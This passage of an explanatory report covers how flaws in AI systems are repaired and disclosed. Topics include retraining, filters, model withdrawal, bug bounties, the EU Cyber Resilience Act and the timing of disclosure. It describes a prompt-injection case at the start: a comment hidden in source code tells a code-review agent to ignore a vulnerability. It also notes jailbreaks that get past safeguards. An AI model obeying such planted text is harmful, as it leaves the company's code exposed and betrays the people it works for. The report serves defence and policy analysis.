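AI agents can also help write the repairs, but an attacker could use a comment hidden in the source code to tell the agent to ignore a vulnerability. An agent that can change a company's code is therefore open to prompt injection, just as one that reads email is. Czarniak recommends giving such an agent temporary access to only the code it is reviewing.

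### Repairing a model

When a developer runs an AI system on its own servers, a repair can reach every user at once. The table compares two such repairs with two that users had to install.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP memory flaw | 11 August 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 71 days | Install an update |
| NVIDIA Triton | 15 May 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 81 days | Install an update |
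| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months | Nothing |
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 2 months | Nothing |

The last two flaws had no patch gap, but their repairs were narrower. Each repair closed a route for stolen data and left the model vulnerable to prompt injection.

A developer who wants to change the model's own behaviour can retrain it. This takes computing power, and because training adjusts weights that serve many purposes, the developer has to test unrelated abilities again. Prompts that customers refined for the old version may no longer work as well. The weakness may also survive in a new form, as KataGo's did.

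It is quicker to add a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Suppose the filter stops 95% of attempts to misuse the model and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. A service with a million honest requests a day would then turn away 1,000 of them, while an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 5% chance of getting through would need 20 attempts on average. The blocked honest requests may include urgent ones, such as those of Hugging Face's investigators after the July 2026 attack.

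The developer can also withdraw the model, as Microsoft did with Tay. That is the surest way to protect users of a hosted service, but everyone loses the service. Businesses that have built products on the model will press the developer to keep it running.

None of these methods works well after people have downloaded the weights. The developer can delete the original file and publish a better one, but the old copies still work, so the patch gap has no natural end. A downloader can also run the model without the developer's filter. Other people may have trained their own models from the flawed one, and each of those may need a separate repair, as with the inference engines that copied the same unsafe code from one another.

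Few researchers have measured how long a reported weakness in a model remains usable. Fire and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, tested a universal jailbreak based on an idea published online more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many of the models they tried, so it had remained usable for at least that long. They had also contacted the major developers and often found the responses inadequate. Their result doesn't show how many developers had tried to stop the attack and failed.

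### Where people report AI flaws

Someone who finds a bug in an AI company's code can usually report it through the same channel as any other software bug, and may receive a bounty. A report about the model itself is less certain to be accepted, because vendors' policies often exclude jailbreaks and sometimes prompt injection.

Companies sometimes open a separate competition for the weaknesses that worry them most. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past its safeguards on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such prizes give skilled people a reason to look for flaws, but a competition covers only the subjects and dates the company chooses, and outsiders learn little from the results.

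Bounty exclusions save vendors from paying repeatedly for reports of the same unsolved problem, but they leave anyone who finds a new variant with nobody to tell except the public. Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, a finder could show that a model doesn't behave as its developer's documentation says, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without the panel, a vendor that alone decides what counts as a flaw could save money by deciding that a report doesn't describe one.

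A second difficulty is that a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others. The finder of a flaw in ordinary software can usually identify one vendor. Reporting a shared jailbreak to one developer may leave ten others unaware, but a report sent to all of them is more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues' single reporting form would save the finder from writing a different report for each developer, but someone would still have to decide who should receive it.

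Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users.

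The duty should make it harder for a company to keep quiet about attacks on its inference server or desktop assistant. It doesn't cover a flaw that only researchers have exploited, or an attack that the maker hasn't noticed. It may also not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because the Act mainly covers products and the online services those products depend on. The Act was written with software vulnerabilities in mind, so regulators may have to decide whether a jailbreak counts as one.

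### Publishing early or keeping quiet

People who find flaws have long disagreed about how soon to publish them. Supporters of early publication argue that it lets operators protect themselves before a fix exists, by switching off a feature or taking a system offline. Publicity also puts pressure on the people responsible. PHP's developers spent about two years on a memory problem that few outsiders knew about, and an attacker was trying to exploit it before ordinary website owners had heard of it.

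Few operators can do much with an early warning. Hardly any business could have taken its website down for the 71 days between Calif's report and the fix. Publishing the flaw during that time would have given every criminal group a description of it and a reason to try to exploit it. Whittaker says distributing the fix privately probably saved many servers.

Secrecy protects people only for as long as attackers don't find the flaw themselves, and the defenders can't tell when that happens. The risk depends on the rate of rediscovery. If other people find a flaw at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it during *t* years of secrecy is:

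1 − e^(−*rt*)

RAND's data on secret exploits fit a discovery rate of about 0.145 a year. At that rate, the risk that someone else finds a flaw during 71 days of secrecy is only about 3%. The two discoveries of the EDK II flaw were about four months apart, which corresponds to a rate of three a year and raises the 71-day risk to 44%. That is a single case, but if AI tools have made rediscovery anywhere near that common, developers can no longer safely spend several months on a fix. A short period of secrecy with a fixed end date keeps most of the benefit, if the developer has enough people to meet the deadline.

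A fixed disclosure deadline works less well for weaknesses in a model, since there may be no repair to wait for. Keeping a jailbreak secret indefinitely leaves buyers unaware of it, while publishing the exact prompt gives attackers something they can use immediately. A finder can instead publish the kind of weakness and the uses it makes unsafe, and give the prompt only to developers. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that strangers can get past its safeguards, but doesn't need the prompt itself. Wiz similarly withheld the details of the last step of its attack on Triton.
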